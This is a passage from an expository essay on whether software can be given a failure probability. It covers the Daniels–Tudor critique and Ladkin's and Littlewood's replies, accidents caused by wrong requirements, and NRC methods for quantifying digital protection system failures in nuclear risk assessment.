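The urn model gives a probability of failure for a program whose runs are independent, alike and correctly scored. Critics answer that hardly any real program meets those conditions, and that a number calculated as if it did will mislead people. Few of them have set out the case in full. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, note that many practising engineers distrust the statistical approach, although no academic paper had challenged it. Both work for British software safety companies. Industry is lobbying to use software that wasn't developed to any safety standard, provided that it has a long enough service history. They worry that if a clean history proves less than the formulas suggest, relying on those formulas could let bad software into aircraft.

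They begin with the familiar contrast between metal, which corrodes and cracks, and code, which does neither. Asked for a program's reliability, they would say it is either 1 or 0, an answer they admit does not tend to satisfy mechanical engineers. But most of their argument does not depend on determinism. They accept that each run succeeds or fails, but deny that the chance of success stays the same from one run to the next, as a Bernoulli process requires. They give five examples, and Ladkin replied to each example six months later.

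### Five examples and Ladkin's replies

In the first example, a program adds one to a 16-bit counter on every run. The counter can hold values up to 65,535, so on run 65,536 it wraps round to zero and the program produces a wrong output. Annex D of IEC 61508 gives 46,000 failure-free demands as the number needed to support SIL 3 with 99% confidence. A supplier who applied that figure directly would have claimed SIL 3 almost 20,000 runs before the failure.

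Ladkin objects that Daniels and Tudor never define a trial. The runs in their example are not a Bernoulli process, because nobody resets the program between them, as with his own one-byte counter. He agrees with them that an engineer can't just take a number from Annex D's table and assume that it applies. So the example misuses the table, but it describes a great deal of software, since most programs keep some data from one run to the next. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, point out that they explained how to handle such programs in a 1997 report for the European Space Agency. An engineer still has to examine the program to find out that it keeps a counter.

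The second program mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail on 29 February 2020. Daniels and Tudor say that the clean record would have given "a high degree of confidence" in the program. Ladkin asks where this confidence comes from. The date is an input to the program, and the record contains only past dates, so it supports no conclusion about how the program handles later ones. Littlewood and Strigini call the error a textbook mistake and note that Daniels and Tudor cite no case of anyone making it.

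One copy's 35,040 hours would be too few for an assessor anyway, because Annex D requires three million hours to support even SIL 1 with 95% confidence. But a hundred copies would together pass three million hours within the same four years, and then all fail on the same day. Ladkin proposes separating the part of the program that depends on the date, checking that part by analysing the code, and using statistics for the rest. He admits that this may not succeed. It also works only if the engineers know that the date is an input, and the makers of the ship's radar did not know that their radar depended on satellite signals. Ladkin accepts that unrecognized inputs are a real problem that every evaluation has to address.

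For the third example, Daniels and Tudor cite an analysis of a numerical library in which about 80% of the components had no known defects. If an application has ten components and ten defects, two of the components most likely contain all ten defects. Finding one defect should therefore make an engineer more suspicious of the code around it. Ladkin says he does not see what this has to do with Bernoulli processes. He is right for a program that nobody changes, because its pfd does not depend on how the faults are grouped in the code.

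Clustering starts to matter when somebody repairs the program. Daniels and Tudor compare a program that has run for 10,000 hours without failing with one that failed ten times in the same period and had each fault fixed. Neither now has any known defects, but anyone would expect more failures from the second. Some models predict how reliability grows as developers remove faults, including one Littlewood proposed in 1973, but Daniels and Tudor know of none that takes clustering into account.

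Their fourth example is software with hidden modes. A program may have a debugging or update mode that it should never enter in service. Developers also hide jokes in some programs. In Excel 97, for example, a particular sequence of keystrokes and clicks starts a flight simulator. Ladkin replies that the sequence is just another input. If users stumble on it at random, the failures it causes belong in the statistics with the others. If they don't, he says, "that indeed makes for difficulties in modelling". He concedes more here than he seems to, because Daniels and Tudor also have malicious code in mind. An attacker can choose a trigger that no tester will think of and decide when to use it, and an operational profile compiled from past use gives no information about that decision.

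The last example compares running one copy of a program for a million hours with running a million copies for an hour each. Statistically, both give a million hours of operation, but Daniels and Tudor say the second gives no confidence that the program will run for even two hours. Ladkin restates the comparison in terms of trials and says that a million trials of one copy seem to be the same process, or very nearly, as one trial each of a million copies. He finds no argument to the contrary in Daniels and Tudor's paper.

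Ladkin is right if every trial begins with a reset, but not otherwise. Suppose the 16-bit counter from the first example goes up once a second, so that it overflows after a little more than 18 hours. A million copies that run for an hour each will accumulate a million hours without failure, even though every one of them would have failed within 19 hours if left running. A Poisson process would not help, because it also assumes a constant rate.

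The two sides are fairly close on the examples. Daniels and Tudor accept that a constant chance of success may be a fair assumption for a safety interlock that consists of pure logic and keeps no data. Such an interlock is similar to Ladkin's reactor shutdown device. Ladkin (2022) called the paper's warning against misusing statistics apt in his first reaction to it, a message headed *Safety-Critical Systems eJournal*. The two sides still disagree about how much software resembles the interlock and what to do about software that does not.

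Littlewood and Strigini sort the objections into misuse of a model, models that do not fit, and shortage of evidence. They concede the most on evidence, as Littlewood had already done for the airliner target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. But many safety systems have much easier targets. The target for the main software-based protection system of the Sizewell B reactor in England was less than one failure in 1,000 demands, partly because the system had a hard-wired backup, and statistical testing eventually demonstrated with high confidence that it met this target. Daniels and Tudor therefore go too far when they call the Bernoulli model "fundamentally flawed".

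### Failures that come in bursts

Daniels and Tudor invented their programs to make a point, but Bishop (1993) examined two real ones in *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles*. These Fortran programs came from an experiment in which separate versions performed the same task, deciding when to shut down a reactor, using a specification from the UK Atomic Energy Authority. Bishop analysed 30 known faults. For each, he took a set of input values that caused a failure, varied them two at a time, and plotted where the program failed.

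All 30 faults occupied connected patches of the input space. Bishop calls these patches "blobs", although many were angular or long and thin. They form because programming mistakes such as a misplaced boundary or a wrong value in a table cause failures across a whole range of neighbouring inputs. The mistyped limit in the shutdown program is one such mistake, since it affects every start-up peak between 30 and 33 bar.

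Patches of failure-causing inputs matter only when each input is related to the one before. When Bishop drew the inputs at random from their whole range, the times between failures fitted a constant chance of failure. But pressures and temperatures in a real plant change little from one reading to the next, so he also tried moving each input by a small random step per cycle (one round of reading the inputs and computing the outputs). The average proportion of failing cycles stayed about the same, but the failures came in bursts, with long periods without any in between. The longer the program had gone without failing, the less likely it was to fail on the next cycle.

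The effect can be large. In one of Bishop's simulations, the fault covered 10% of the input space, so with independent inputs the program would have failed on about one cycle in ten. Bishop instead let the inputs change by at most 3% per cycle. Just after the program recovered from a failure, the average wait for the next one was over 100 cycles. After 100 cycles without a failure, the expected further wait was more than 1,000 cycles, and it eventually rose to more than 5,000, because by then the inputs had usually moved far from the region that triggered the fault.

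The pattern changes if the inputs move steadily in one direction, because each success then brings them nearer to a patch and failure becomes more likely. Faster changes also shorten the time between failures. Bishop gives the example of software that works while an aircraft flies straight and level but fails when the pilot aborts a landing. Restarting the software would help little while the conditions remained similar.

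Bishop warns that his programs were fairly simple and that many of the faults were large ones, which developers had found before the software was finished. Faults that survive into service may differ. Still, he argues on theoretical grounds that patches are likely in any program, although a single fault in a complicated program may produce several.

Bishop's result shows that consecutive cycles are poor trials. It does not show that software has no probability of failure, since there was still a long-run average per cycle. For a protection system, the natural trial is a whole demand, such as one complete rise in pressure, however many times the computer reads the sensor during it. Littlewood and Strigini think the Bernoulli model is reasonable for reactor protection because a year may pass between demands. Bishop's result is most damaging to suppliers who offer thousands of failure-free operating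 hours as evidence, because those hours may have covered only a small part of the input space. Bishop suggests testing with larger steps than normal, which covers more of the space in the same time.

### Requirements that were met and were wrong

All these arguments assume that someone can tell a failure from a success. Nancy Leveson, a professor at MIT, has argued for decades that software usually contributes to accidents by doing what its specification required. In *Cost-Effective Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she defines an accident as an undesired and unplanned event that results in a loss, a definition that doesn't require any component to fail. Leveson and Turner (1993) write in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* that most computer-related accidents have involved errors in the requirements, such as omissions and mishandled conditions in the environment, rather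 than errors in the code. In a later column, quoted in a blog post by egdaylight, Leveson attributes "virtually all accidents involving software" to unsafe requirements.

Daniels and Tudor give examples from aviation. In September 1993 an Airbus A320 ran off the end of the runway at Warsaw. Its software was required to deploy the ground spoilers and thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after touchdown, only when both main landing gear legs registered weight on the wheels. This requirement delayed their deployment and contributed to the accident. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, a sensor that measures the angle of the oncoming air failed, and the requirements for a flight control program called MCAS led it to respond by trimming the nose fully down.

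The shutdown program shows why this makes a failure rate hard to measure. Suppose the programmer made no typing mistake and the specification itself gave 33 bar as the start-up limit. Testers compare the program with its specification, so when the pressure peaks at 31 bar and the program does nothing, they record a success. They could run a million such tests without seeing a failure, even though the program would still leave Plant A unprotected on one demand in 10,000.

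Littlewood and Strigini offer a partial answer by defining failure in terms of the system's effect on its user. Under this definition, Warsaw and the 737 MAX crashes were system failures, and an analyst can count them like any others. The definition works well for service records, because crashes are easy to notice. It works less well in testing before service. To judge a run independently of the requirements, a tester needs another source for the correct result, and may share the blind spot of the people who wrote the requirements. The accuracy of a pfd measured in testing is therefore limited by how well the testers understand what the system should do.

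In the 737 MAX crashes, there was also hardly any uncertainty about the program's behavior that a probability could measure. Engineers can estimate how often a sensor fails, and the program's response to the failure followed from the requirements. An analyst who asked what the program would do with a false reading could have worked out the answer without a failure rate for software.

### The aviation record

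Civil aviation is the critics' best evidence that engineers can do without such rates. DO-178C, which warns analysts not to treat software levels as failure rates, has much the same core as DO-178B, the 1992 version. In January 2022, Daniels and Tudor wrote that the two standards had been in use for almost 30 years and that the world's fleet had 27,012 commercial jets. They said investigators had not attributed any hull loss in passenger service during that time to a failure of DO-178B software "to implement its requirements correctly".

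That wording counts only hull losses, which are accidents that destroy an aircraft or damage it beyond economic repair. The phrase about requirements also excludes the 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. Daniels and Tudor acknowledge that software contributed to a small number of accidents and in-flight upsets, and they call requirements the weak link. Their claim is about how faithfully developers turn requirements into code, and the record on that is remarkable.

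Littlewood and Strigini agree that it is "extraordinarily impressive", but point out that an argument from 30 years of experience is a statistical argument without the numbers. If Daniels and Tudor mean that following the standard ensures a catastrophic failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour, they would have to show that most systems achieved that rate and that the standard was the reason. They could then state a probability that the next aircraft type will achieve it too. Littlewood and Strigini would welcome even a rough figure of this kind, though they expect that on its own it would leave too high a chance of a catastrophe during an aircraft type's life.

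The reason for the good record is not obvious either. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, discusses several possible explanations. He also warns that aircraft systems and air traffic control are becoming more closely connected, which makes certification harder. If he is right, the past record may be a weaker guide to future aircraft than its length suggests.

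### Numbers that hid the software

Some critics think that a failure rate for software is worse than useless because it makes people stop looking for faults. Their best example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose race conditions killed patients. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had replaced many of the earlier models' hardware safeguards with software. In a fault tree analysis of the machine's safety in March 1983, AECL assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 × 10⁻⁹ to "Computer selects wrong mode". The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays, and the X-ray mode used a far stronger beam. Leveson and Turner found no justification for either number.

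AECL's stated assumptions explain how the numbers could be so small. The analysts assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and they left out any remaining software errors. They attributed computer errors to faulty hardware and to random disturbances such as alpha particles. The boxes labelled "computer" therefore apparently covered only the hardware. Eleven machines had been installed, and between June 1985 and January 1987 there were six known accidents in which patients received massive overdoses.

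AECL remained confident in its figures after the first accidents. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, its engineers could not reproduce the malfunction but suspected a small switch that reported the position of a turntable. They redesigned that part of the machine and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved "by at least five orders of magnitude". AECL also told the American regulator that it could not be sure of the cause. Leveson and Turner think software probably caused the Hamilton overdose, because it was so similar to a later one in Yakima, Washington, that investigators attributed to software.

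A later AECL analysis did include software, assigning every software event a "generic failure rate" of 10⁻⁴ per hour. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a companion piece to Leveson and Turner's article, compares this to giving every kind of failure in a car the same rate. It acknowledges that the fault trees were useful for showing which combinations of events led to harm. However, AECL changed the machine because of a code inspection. The consultant found no faulty paths in the functions that scanned the beam and selected its energy, but the code was too complex for him to be confident about them. AECL therefore fitted interlocks that did not depend on the computer. The older Therac-20 had contained one of the same software errors, but its hardware interlocks had prevented any injuries.

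The Therac-25 is a strong warning against invented numbers but weaker evidence against measured ones, since nobody had estimated 10⁻¹¹ from trials of the software. AECL made the same mistake as the engineers who leave the box marked s out of their fault tree, but its mistake was harder to spot because its tree still had a box with a number in it.

Ariane 501's designers also thought about failure in terms of hardware, although they had no misleading number. On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. It had two inertial reference systems, which measure a rocket's attitude and movement, so that one could take over if the other failed. The two systems had the same hardware and ran the same software, which came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. A routine that served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off tried to convert a value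 that was too large, and both units shut down almost simultaneously.

Ariane 5's two inertial reference systems shut down because their specification required the processor to stop after any software exception. That is sensible if a part has broken and a working spare is available. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the requirement to a culture "of only addressing random hardware failures". Software, the board wrote, "does not fail in the same sense as a mechanical system". The Ariane programme had assumed that software was correct until shown to be faulty, and the board wanted engineers to assume that it is faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct.

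Both sides can cite this accident as evidence. For Daniels and Tudor, it shows how a small change of environment can cause software with a good history to fail. For Littlewood, the operational profile had changed, so no statistician should have applied Ariane 4's record to Ariane 5. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the specification for the units, so nobody tested the units on that trajectory. According to the board, a ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the fault.

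### What the critics would have instead

Daniels and Tudor would keep development assurance and add formal proof wherever practicable. In development assurance, developers meet objectives for planning, reviewing and testing, and an authority checks that they have done so. In a formal proof, engineers describe a program and its requirements mathematically, then prove that the program meets the requirements for every input the description covers. A proof that the pressure limit is correct would cover start-up peaks of 31 bar even if no test produced one. Daniels and Tudor regard formal methods as the only available techniques that can accurately predict what software will do before anyone runs it.

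Their own evidence for these methods is mostly about speed. In a 2018 trial at Warwick University, engineers checked six automotive functions in which the organizers had planted 48 errors. Human reviewers, users of a commercial tool and users of a formal tool each found all 48, and the formal tool also found one that nobody had planted. The formal tool, which belongs to Tudor's company, D-RisQ, cut the time by 60 to 80%. Because all three methods found the planted errors, the trial is better evidence about speed than about how safe the resulting software would be.

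Daniels and Tudor would also trust one very good program more than two written by separate teams, although they say Europe's aviation regulator favours using two. They cite a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which independently written programs were individually very reliable but failed on the same tests substantially more often than expected. Les Hatton later calculated from the same data that a majority vote among three versions would still be five to nine times more reliable than a single version, a useful gain but far less than if the versions failed independently. Daniels and Tudor reply that developers have since become better at making one good version.

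None of this deals with wrong requirements. Leveson, in the column that egdaylight quotes, says that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models". Daniels and Tudor hope that formal languages will make requirements complete and unambiguous, but an unambiguous requirement can still be wrong. The rule about weight on both landing gear legs at Warsaw was clear, and a program could satisfy it on every input.

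Leveson prefers to start with a hazard analysis of the whole system, including its operators. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, then ask when it would be dangerous for a person or computer to take each action, omit it or take it too late. For the A320, they would ask when it could be dangerous for the spoilers to stay shut. One answer is when the aircraft is on the runway but one landing gear leg does not register weight. The designers can then change the rule or add another way to deploy the spoilers, and neither change requires a probability. But analysts can miss a dangerous circumstance, and the method does not provide a probability that they have.

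### Deciding without a number

Even with a perfect list of hazards, someone must still decide whether the system is safe enough to use. Ladkin describes a colleague, Michael, whose company makes sensors for industrial processes. The sensors contain software that has not failed in decades but is older than the 2010 edition of IEC 61508. As Ladkin reads the standard, Michael would have to rewrite the software before anyone could use the sensors in a new safety application, replacing code that has a long, good record with code that has none. The "proven in use" route might spare him this, but it requires the kind of evidence from service that Daniels and Tudor distrust.

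Littlewood and Strigini think society has to decide whether the risk from a system is tolerable, and that "we used accepted best practice" is not a good enough answer when the system is highly critical. When a critic on the mailing list attacked the use of statistics in 2015, Littlewood referred him to a British document on how much risk from nuclear power stations is tolerable.

Suppose that the pressure vessel has one dangerous rise in pressure a year, that it explodes whenever the protection fails, and that the regulator will accept no more than one explosion in 10,000 years on average. If she licenses the plant, she is treating the protection system as failing on no more than one demand in 10,000, and therefore judging that the shared program fails no more often than that. She may have been persuaded by proofs, code reviews and a careful hazard analysis, without ever seeing a value for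 s. If she thought the program failed once in 1,000 demands, she would have to refuse the licence.

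## How nuclear risk analysts put software faults into their models

The regulator who licensed that plant never had to write down a value for s, but analysts who carry out a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of a nuclear power station do. They calculate how often accidents would damage the reactor's core, using fault trees in which they must put a number in every box. The protection systems in those trees were traditionally analogue. As operators replace them with computers, more of the trees include a box for s.

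Many nuclear risk analysts accept that a program's response to a given input is fixed, but they use a probability to express their uncertainty about which faults the program contains and what inputs a future accident will bring.

### What the Brookhaven workshop agreed

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has encouraged the use of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) in all its regulatory work since 1995, as far as methods and data allow. The digital systems subcommittee of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards wanted a "philosophical basis" for including software failures in risk assessments, so in 2008 the NRC asked Brookhaven National Laboratory to organize a meeting. Specialists in software reliability and PRA came from around the world, and Brookhaven reported their conclusions in 2009.

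NRC's *Development of Quantitative Software Reliability Models for Digital Protection Systems* (2013) reproduces what they agreed. They called software failure "basically a deterministic process". Because people know too little to account for every variable in that process, the experts said, they describe it with a probability model. They also agreed on four points:

1. Software fails.
2. Analysts can treat the occurrence of software failures probabilistically.
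3. Failure rates and probabilities for software are meaningful.
4. Analysts can include them in reliability models of digital systems.

The first point had evidence behind it, but it did not stay settled. *A Review of Software-Induced Failure Experience*, by Chu, Martinez-Guridi and colleagues at Brookhaven, collected cases from nuclear plants and several other industries. At an ACRS subcommittee meeting in November 2014, however, some members objected that software is deterministic and that NRC's definition of software failure ignored this. According to NRC's *Certification of the Minutes of the Meeting of the ACRS Subcommittee* (2015), the meeting ended with the more cautious wording that digital systems fail, and software defects cause some of those failures, but software has no failure modes in isolation.

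The workshop's reasoning is close to Littlewood's, but Littlewood derives the randomness mainly from the inputs, which arrive unpredictably. The workshop derived it from incomplete knowledge, which can include ignorance about the program itself. This makes the position easier to defend against someone who insists that code either works or doesn't, but it makes the resulting number harder to check, because a plant's records don't show how much an analyst doesn't know.

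### A frequency and a degree of belief

If an engineer says that the shutdown program fails once in 10,000 demands, that is a frequency, which anyone could check by counting failures over enough demands. An engineer who is 95% sure that the program has no fatal fault is expressing a degree of belief, since the program already either has such a fault or doesn't.

Both statements can lead to the same number in the fault tree. Suppose the second engineer thinks that a fatal fault, if there is one, would make the program fail once in 500 demands. Her probability of failure on the next demand is then 5% of 1 in 500, which is 1 in 10,000.

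The two engineers nevertheless make different predictions. Over 10,000 demands, the first expects about one failure and sees a 63% chance of at least one. The second thinks there will probably be none, but sees a 5% chance that the program has a fatal fault and would fail about 20 times if nobody repaired it. After a single failure, the first engineer could blame bad luck and keep roughly the same estimate. The second would know that the program had the fault and would raise her estimate to 1 in 500.

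Analysts can combine the two kinds of probability by treating the program's pfd as an unknown frequency and expressing their belief about its value as a probability distribution. They then put the mean of that distribution into the fault tree. The mean is enough for a single demand, but it can be misleading for many demands or many plants. In the second engineer's case, a hundred plants with similar demands would either all be safe from this fault or all be exposed to it.

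The workshop did not settle how to estimate the probabilities. In 2013 the NRC compared the available methods against ten criteria, such as whether a method takes account of operating conditions and whether it can demonstrate high reliability. Methods that extrapolate from the rate at which developers find and fix faults did badly, partly because safety-critical programs produce too few failures to extrapolate from. The NRC chose two methods for further work: statistical testing, and networks that start from the quality of development.

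### Failures that depend on the accident

A 1999 paper by Chris Garrett and George Apostolakis influenced the testing method. They argued that a software failure depends on its context, meaning the state of the plant and of the system when the program runs. Because some contexts make failure practically certain, they said analysts should look for these "error-forcing" contexts and estimate how likely each one is. Apostolakis was chairing the digital subcommittee by April 2008, according to an NRC meeting transcript.

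For the shutdown program, the error-forcing context is a cold start-up in which the pressure peaks between 30 and 33 bar. An analyst might find it by working backwards from "the valve stays open" through the program's logic, and plant engineers could then estimate how often it occurs. The method uses models of the software and the plant to produce a list of dangerous contexts with their probabilities. Its weakness is that someone who finds such a context will normally correct the program, so the probability required for the fault tree is that of the contexts nobody has found. The search is still worth doing for the corrections alone, and NRC cites a successful demonstration by Guarro in a risk assessment for a space application.

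The box in the fault tree therefore represents the program failing in a particular accident sequence. A PRA follows separate sequences, such as a small coolant leak or a ruptured steam generator tube. Each exposes the protection system to a different pattern of pressures and temperatures, so the same program can have a different pfd in each, as the shutdown program did at plants A and B.

Analysts also have to separate different kinds of wrong behaviour. For a protection system that fails to shut down a reactor during a leak, they need a probability of failure on demand (pfd). If the system shuts the reactor down when nothing is wrong, they need a yearly rate, because each unneeded shutdown starts a new sequence of events. The NRC expected analysts to estimate that rate from operating experience where they had enough of it, and concentrated its own research on failures to act.

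### Ten thousand simulated accidents

In *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach* (2017), Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues built their tests from the accident sequences in an existing PRA. They worked on the Advanced Test Reactor at Idaho National Laboratory, which irradiates samples of fuel and other materials. Some samples sit in loops of pressurized water that pass through the core. A computer system controls the flow, temperature and pressure in one loop. Because a disturbance in the loop can raise the reactor's power, the system also has to trip (shut down) the reactor when two out of three sensors pass a limit.

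The reactor's PRA listed combinations of component failures that could cause such a disturbance. Chu and colleagues took the top 200, which account for about 99% of the expected disturbances, and drew 10,000 cases from them in proportion to how often each combination would occur. They then filled in details that the PRA omitted. For example, if a flow valve closed by mistake, they drew a closing time between 15 and 45 seconds. A simulation of the loop turned each case into a series of sensor readings, and a test computer sent these to the control system ten times a second. In the final run, every case ended with two seconds of readings that cleared the alarm, so that the next case would start from the same state. Ladkin asks for a similar reset between trials, though his shutdown device also clears its memory.

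In the final run of 10,000 tests, the system tripped within the expected period in 9,939 cases, late in 45 and early in 16. Chu and colleagues traced the mistimed trips to small inaccuracies in the electronics that convert signals into numbers. When they corrected the readings for the average error, no trips were late and only four were early, by at most 0.2 seconds. They therefore counted no software failures.

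They turned this into a probability using Bayes' theorem, which specifies how evidence should change a degree of belief. They first treated every pfd from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After 10,000 successes, the average of their distribution was about 1 in 10,000, with a 90% probability that the pfd lay between 5 and 300 in a million.

The average matches the system's reliability target, also 1 in 10,000, because the team chose the number of tests so that a run without failures would produce that figure. Any system that passed every test would have received the same average, so the informative result is that this system passed.

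Whether the system passed depends partly on judgement. An earlier run of the same 10,000 cases produced 27 late trips, 964 early ones and one case in which the system apparently didn't trip at all. Chu and colleagues reran that case 100 times without reproducing the failure and attributed it to the test equipment. They may well be right, but the control system and the test computer ran on separate clocks, so the reruns did not repeat the exact timing and could have missed a fault that depends on it. If they had counted the case as a failure in 10,000 tests, the average failure probability would have doubled to 2 in 10,000. Counting the 45 late trips of the final run as failures gives 46 in 10,000, which they report under hardware.

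The other weak point is the realism of the tests. Three combinations of failures account for about 86% of the expected disturbances, so most of the 10,000 cases were variations on those three. That is right for estimating an overall pfd, but it means rare disturbances were tested little. The simulation was also crudest for the cooling systems outside the loop, where failures may be the main source of disturbances. All the cases assumed that the reactor was at full power.

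The exact figure hardly matters for this reactor, because a separate protection system always backs up the loop's control system. Chu and colleagues found that a larger pfd would not significantly change the frequency of core damage. A power station's main protection system must meet a stricter standard. NRC expected a digital one to match the analogue system it replaced, with a pfd of about 1 in 100,000. Showing this would take hundreds of thousands of failure-free tests, and in 2013 Brookhaven knew of no study that had done it.

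### Scoring the people who built the program

Testing makes no use of what assessors know about how carefully developers worked. IEC 61508 converts that knowledge into a grade, but analysts can also convert it into a probability with a Bayesian belief network. This is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows showing which ones influence which. Each quantity has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of states of the quantities that influence it. When an analyst enters evidence about one quantity, the network updates the probabilities of the others. Littlewood and Strigini, two early proponents of this approach in nuclear safety, worked with Fenton and other colleagues on *Bayesian Belief Network Model for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems* (1997).

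The Brookhaven team and Korean researchers applied such a network to the same loop control system, so its results can be compared directly with those from testing. NRC's *Developing a Bayesian Belief Network Model* (2018) describes the steps. Experts first decided which development activities affect the number of faults, and other experts then estimated how strongly. Someone familiar with the system scored its developers' work as high, medium or low on dozens of activities, from analysing hazards in the requirements to planning the final tests. "Medium" meant good enough for a licensing review. The network used these scores and the program's size to estimate how many faults the developers introduced in each phase and how many they caught. The analysts then used operating experience with other protection software to convert the estimated number of remaining faults into a pfd.

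On average, the network gave about 121 faults introduced and six left at the end. The table compares its estimate of the pfd with the one from testing. (The median for testing follows from the distribution that Chu and colleagues report.)

| Failures per million demands | Statistical testing | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 5 | 0 |
| Median | about 70 | 9 |
| Mean | 100 | 604 |
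| 95th percentile | 300 | 1,420 |

The network's median is far lower than the median from testing, but its mean is six times higher. Under the analysts' distribution, the program has a good chance of being excellent and a small chance of being quite bad, and the bad cases account for most of the mean. Fault trees normally use the mean, so an analyst who used the network would assign the program six times as much risk as one who used the test results, while believing that the program was probably better than those results indicated.

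The fault counts are a reason for caution. If developers introduced 121 faults and left six, they must have removed about 115. Yet the team counted only nine in the system's anomaly reports, and it used that count to adjust the model. Some developers fix mistakes without reporting them, but a gap this large suggests that the experts' general estimates outweighed the evidence about this program.

The advisory committee's subcommittee had raised similar doubts in November 2014, before the network was finished. According to NRC's minutes, the members were sceptical because analysts would have to account carefully for the experts' possible biases, and because fault density, the number of faults for a program of a given size, is difficult to translate into a failure rate. The second difficulty remained in the finished model, which rests on the simplifying assumption that the probability of failure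 is proportional to the number of remaining faults. But the shutdown program, with the same single fault, has a pfd of 1 in 200 at plant B and zero at plant C.

NRC wrote that the results were meant to show whether the method was feasible, and that using them to support regulatory decisions would be "inappropriate". Combining the methods would be more promising. In 2013 Brookhaven planned to start with the network's distribution and update it with the test results. In the testing study, however, Chu and colleagues assumed no prior knowledge, so their estimate depended entirely on the test results.

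Idaho National Laboratory has since developed another network, BAHAMAS, for new systems that have no operating data. It combines a Bayesian network with methods for estimating human error and common-cause failure (Idaho National Laboratory, 2024). According to the laboratory's online description, analysts trace each type of software fault to mistakes people could have made during development, without relying on test data. This may make the experts' reasoning easier to examine, but analysts still need a source for the probabilities of those mistakes.

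Analysts in northern Europe have made more use of service records. The Nordic DIGREL project distinguished between the system software that all the computers in a protection system share and the application programs that carry out particular functions. Many reactors use the digital platform TELEPERM XS, so its system software has a long operating history from which analysts can estimate a failure probability. An application program for one plant has no such history, so the analysts relied on judgements about how complex each program was and how thoroughly its developers had checked it. They also distinguished faults that stop a computer, which can then set its outputs to safe values, from faults that leave it running with wrong outputs. Estimates from service records may miss faults that matter at one plant because other plants have not triggered them.

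### Copies that fail together

All these methods give a figure for one program, but protection systems usually have several channels, and the analyst still has to decide how often they fail together. For hardware, analysts commonly assume that a certain fraction of failures affects every channel, such as the one in twenty in the earlier example. For software failures in identical channels running the same program, NRC assumed that this fraction is effectively one.

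The assumption is cautious, because channels may differ slightly in their readings or timing. But at the 2014 meeting, Bob Enzinna of the reactor supplier AREVA warned that overly conservative assumptions about common-cause failure could lead to counterproductive conclusions, and asked for more attention to the features that stop a failure from spreading. A 2024 study by Idaho National Laboratory analyses software common-cause failure in a highly redundant reactor trip system for which data are limited.

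The obvious remedy is to give each channel a different program. If two teams work separately, each program fails once in 1,000 demands, and the failures are independent, both programs will fail together once in a million demands. John Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in the 1986 experiment that Daniels and Tudor cite. Students at two American universities worked independently to write 27 programs from the same specification, for a simplified missile-defence task. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million randomly generated inputs and compared the answers with those of a separate reference program.

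Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. Eight programs failed at once on two of those inputs. Knight and Leveson later examined the faults with Susan Brilliant and found that some programmers had made equivalent mistakes. Other mistakes were unrelated but still caused failures on the same inputs.

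The programmers were students and the task was small, so the factor of ten does not carry over to reactor software. The experiment does show that using separate teams is not enough to justify multiplying their programs' failure probabilities. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published an explanation the year before. In their model, each input has a difficulty, which is the proportion of the programs teams might write that would fail on it. Even teams that work in complete isolation face the same difficult inputs.

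Suppose that 99% of demands are easy, so that no team's program would fail on them. The other 1% are cold start-ups, which one team in ten would get wrong:

```
Average pfd of one program          = 0.01 × 0.1       = 1 in 1,000
Both fail, if failures independent  = 0.001 × 0.001    = 1 in 1,000,000
Both fail, in the model             = 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 10,000
```

The two programs fail together a hundred times more often than the simple multiplication suggests. If the first program has just failed, the demand must have been a cold start-up, and the chance that the second fails too is 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000. In general, if θ is the difficulty of a randomly chosen demand, the model gives

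```
P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ
```

The variance measures how much the difficulty differs between inputs. It is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so in any realistic case two programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

These are averages over all the pairs of teams someone might hire. In the example, if any team that mishandles cold start-ups mishandles all of them, 99 pairs in 100 will never fail together. The remaining pair will fail together on every cold start-up, which is one demand in 100. An analyst with one particular pair of programs doesn't know which kind it is, so the 1 in 10,000 is partly a degree of belief, like the second engineer's estimate.

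Littlewood and Douglas Miller later showed that two teams' programs can fail together less often than independence predicts if the teams use such different methods that the inputs one finds difficult are easy for the other. This is a reason to have teams use different methods as well as work separately. But different methods won't protect against a wrong requirement given to both teams.

Littlewood and John Rushby have proposed another way to assess two programs, and NRC recommends it as a starting point. It applies when one program is complex and the other is simple enough that it may contain no faults. Suppose the complex program fails once in 1,000 demands, and there is a 5% chance that the simple one has any fault. The two can fail together only if the simple one has a fault, so the chance of a joint failure is at most 5% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 20,000. Multiplying is legitimate here because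 whether the simple program has a fault doesn't depend on which demand arrives. The difficulty is in justifying the 5% from proofs, reviews and the program's simplicity. An engineer's doubts about the two programs may also be linked, for instance if she suspects an error in the requirements that both had to meet.

### How regulators use the results

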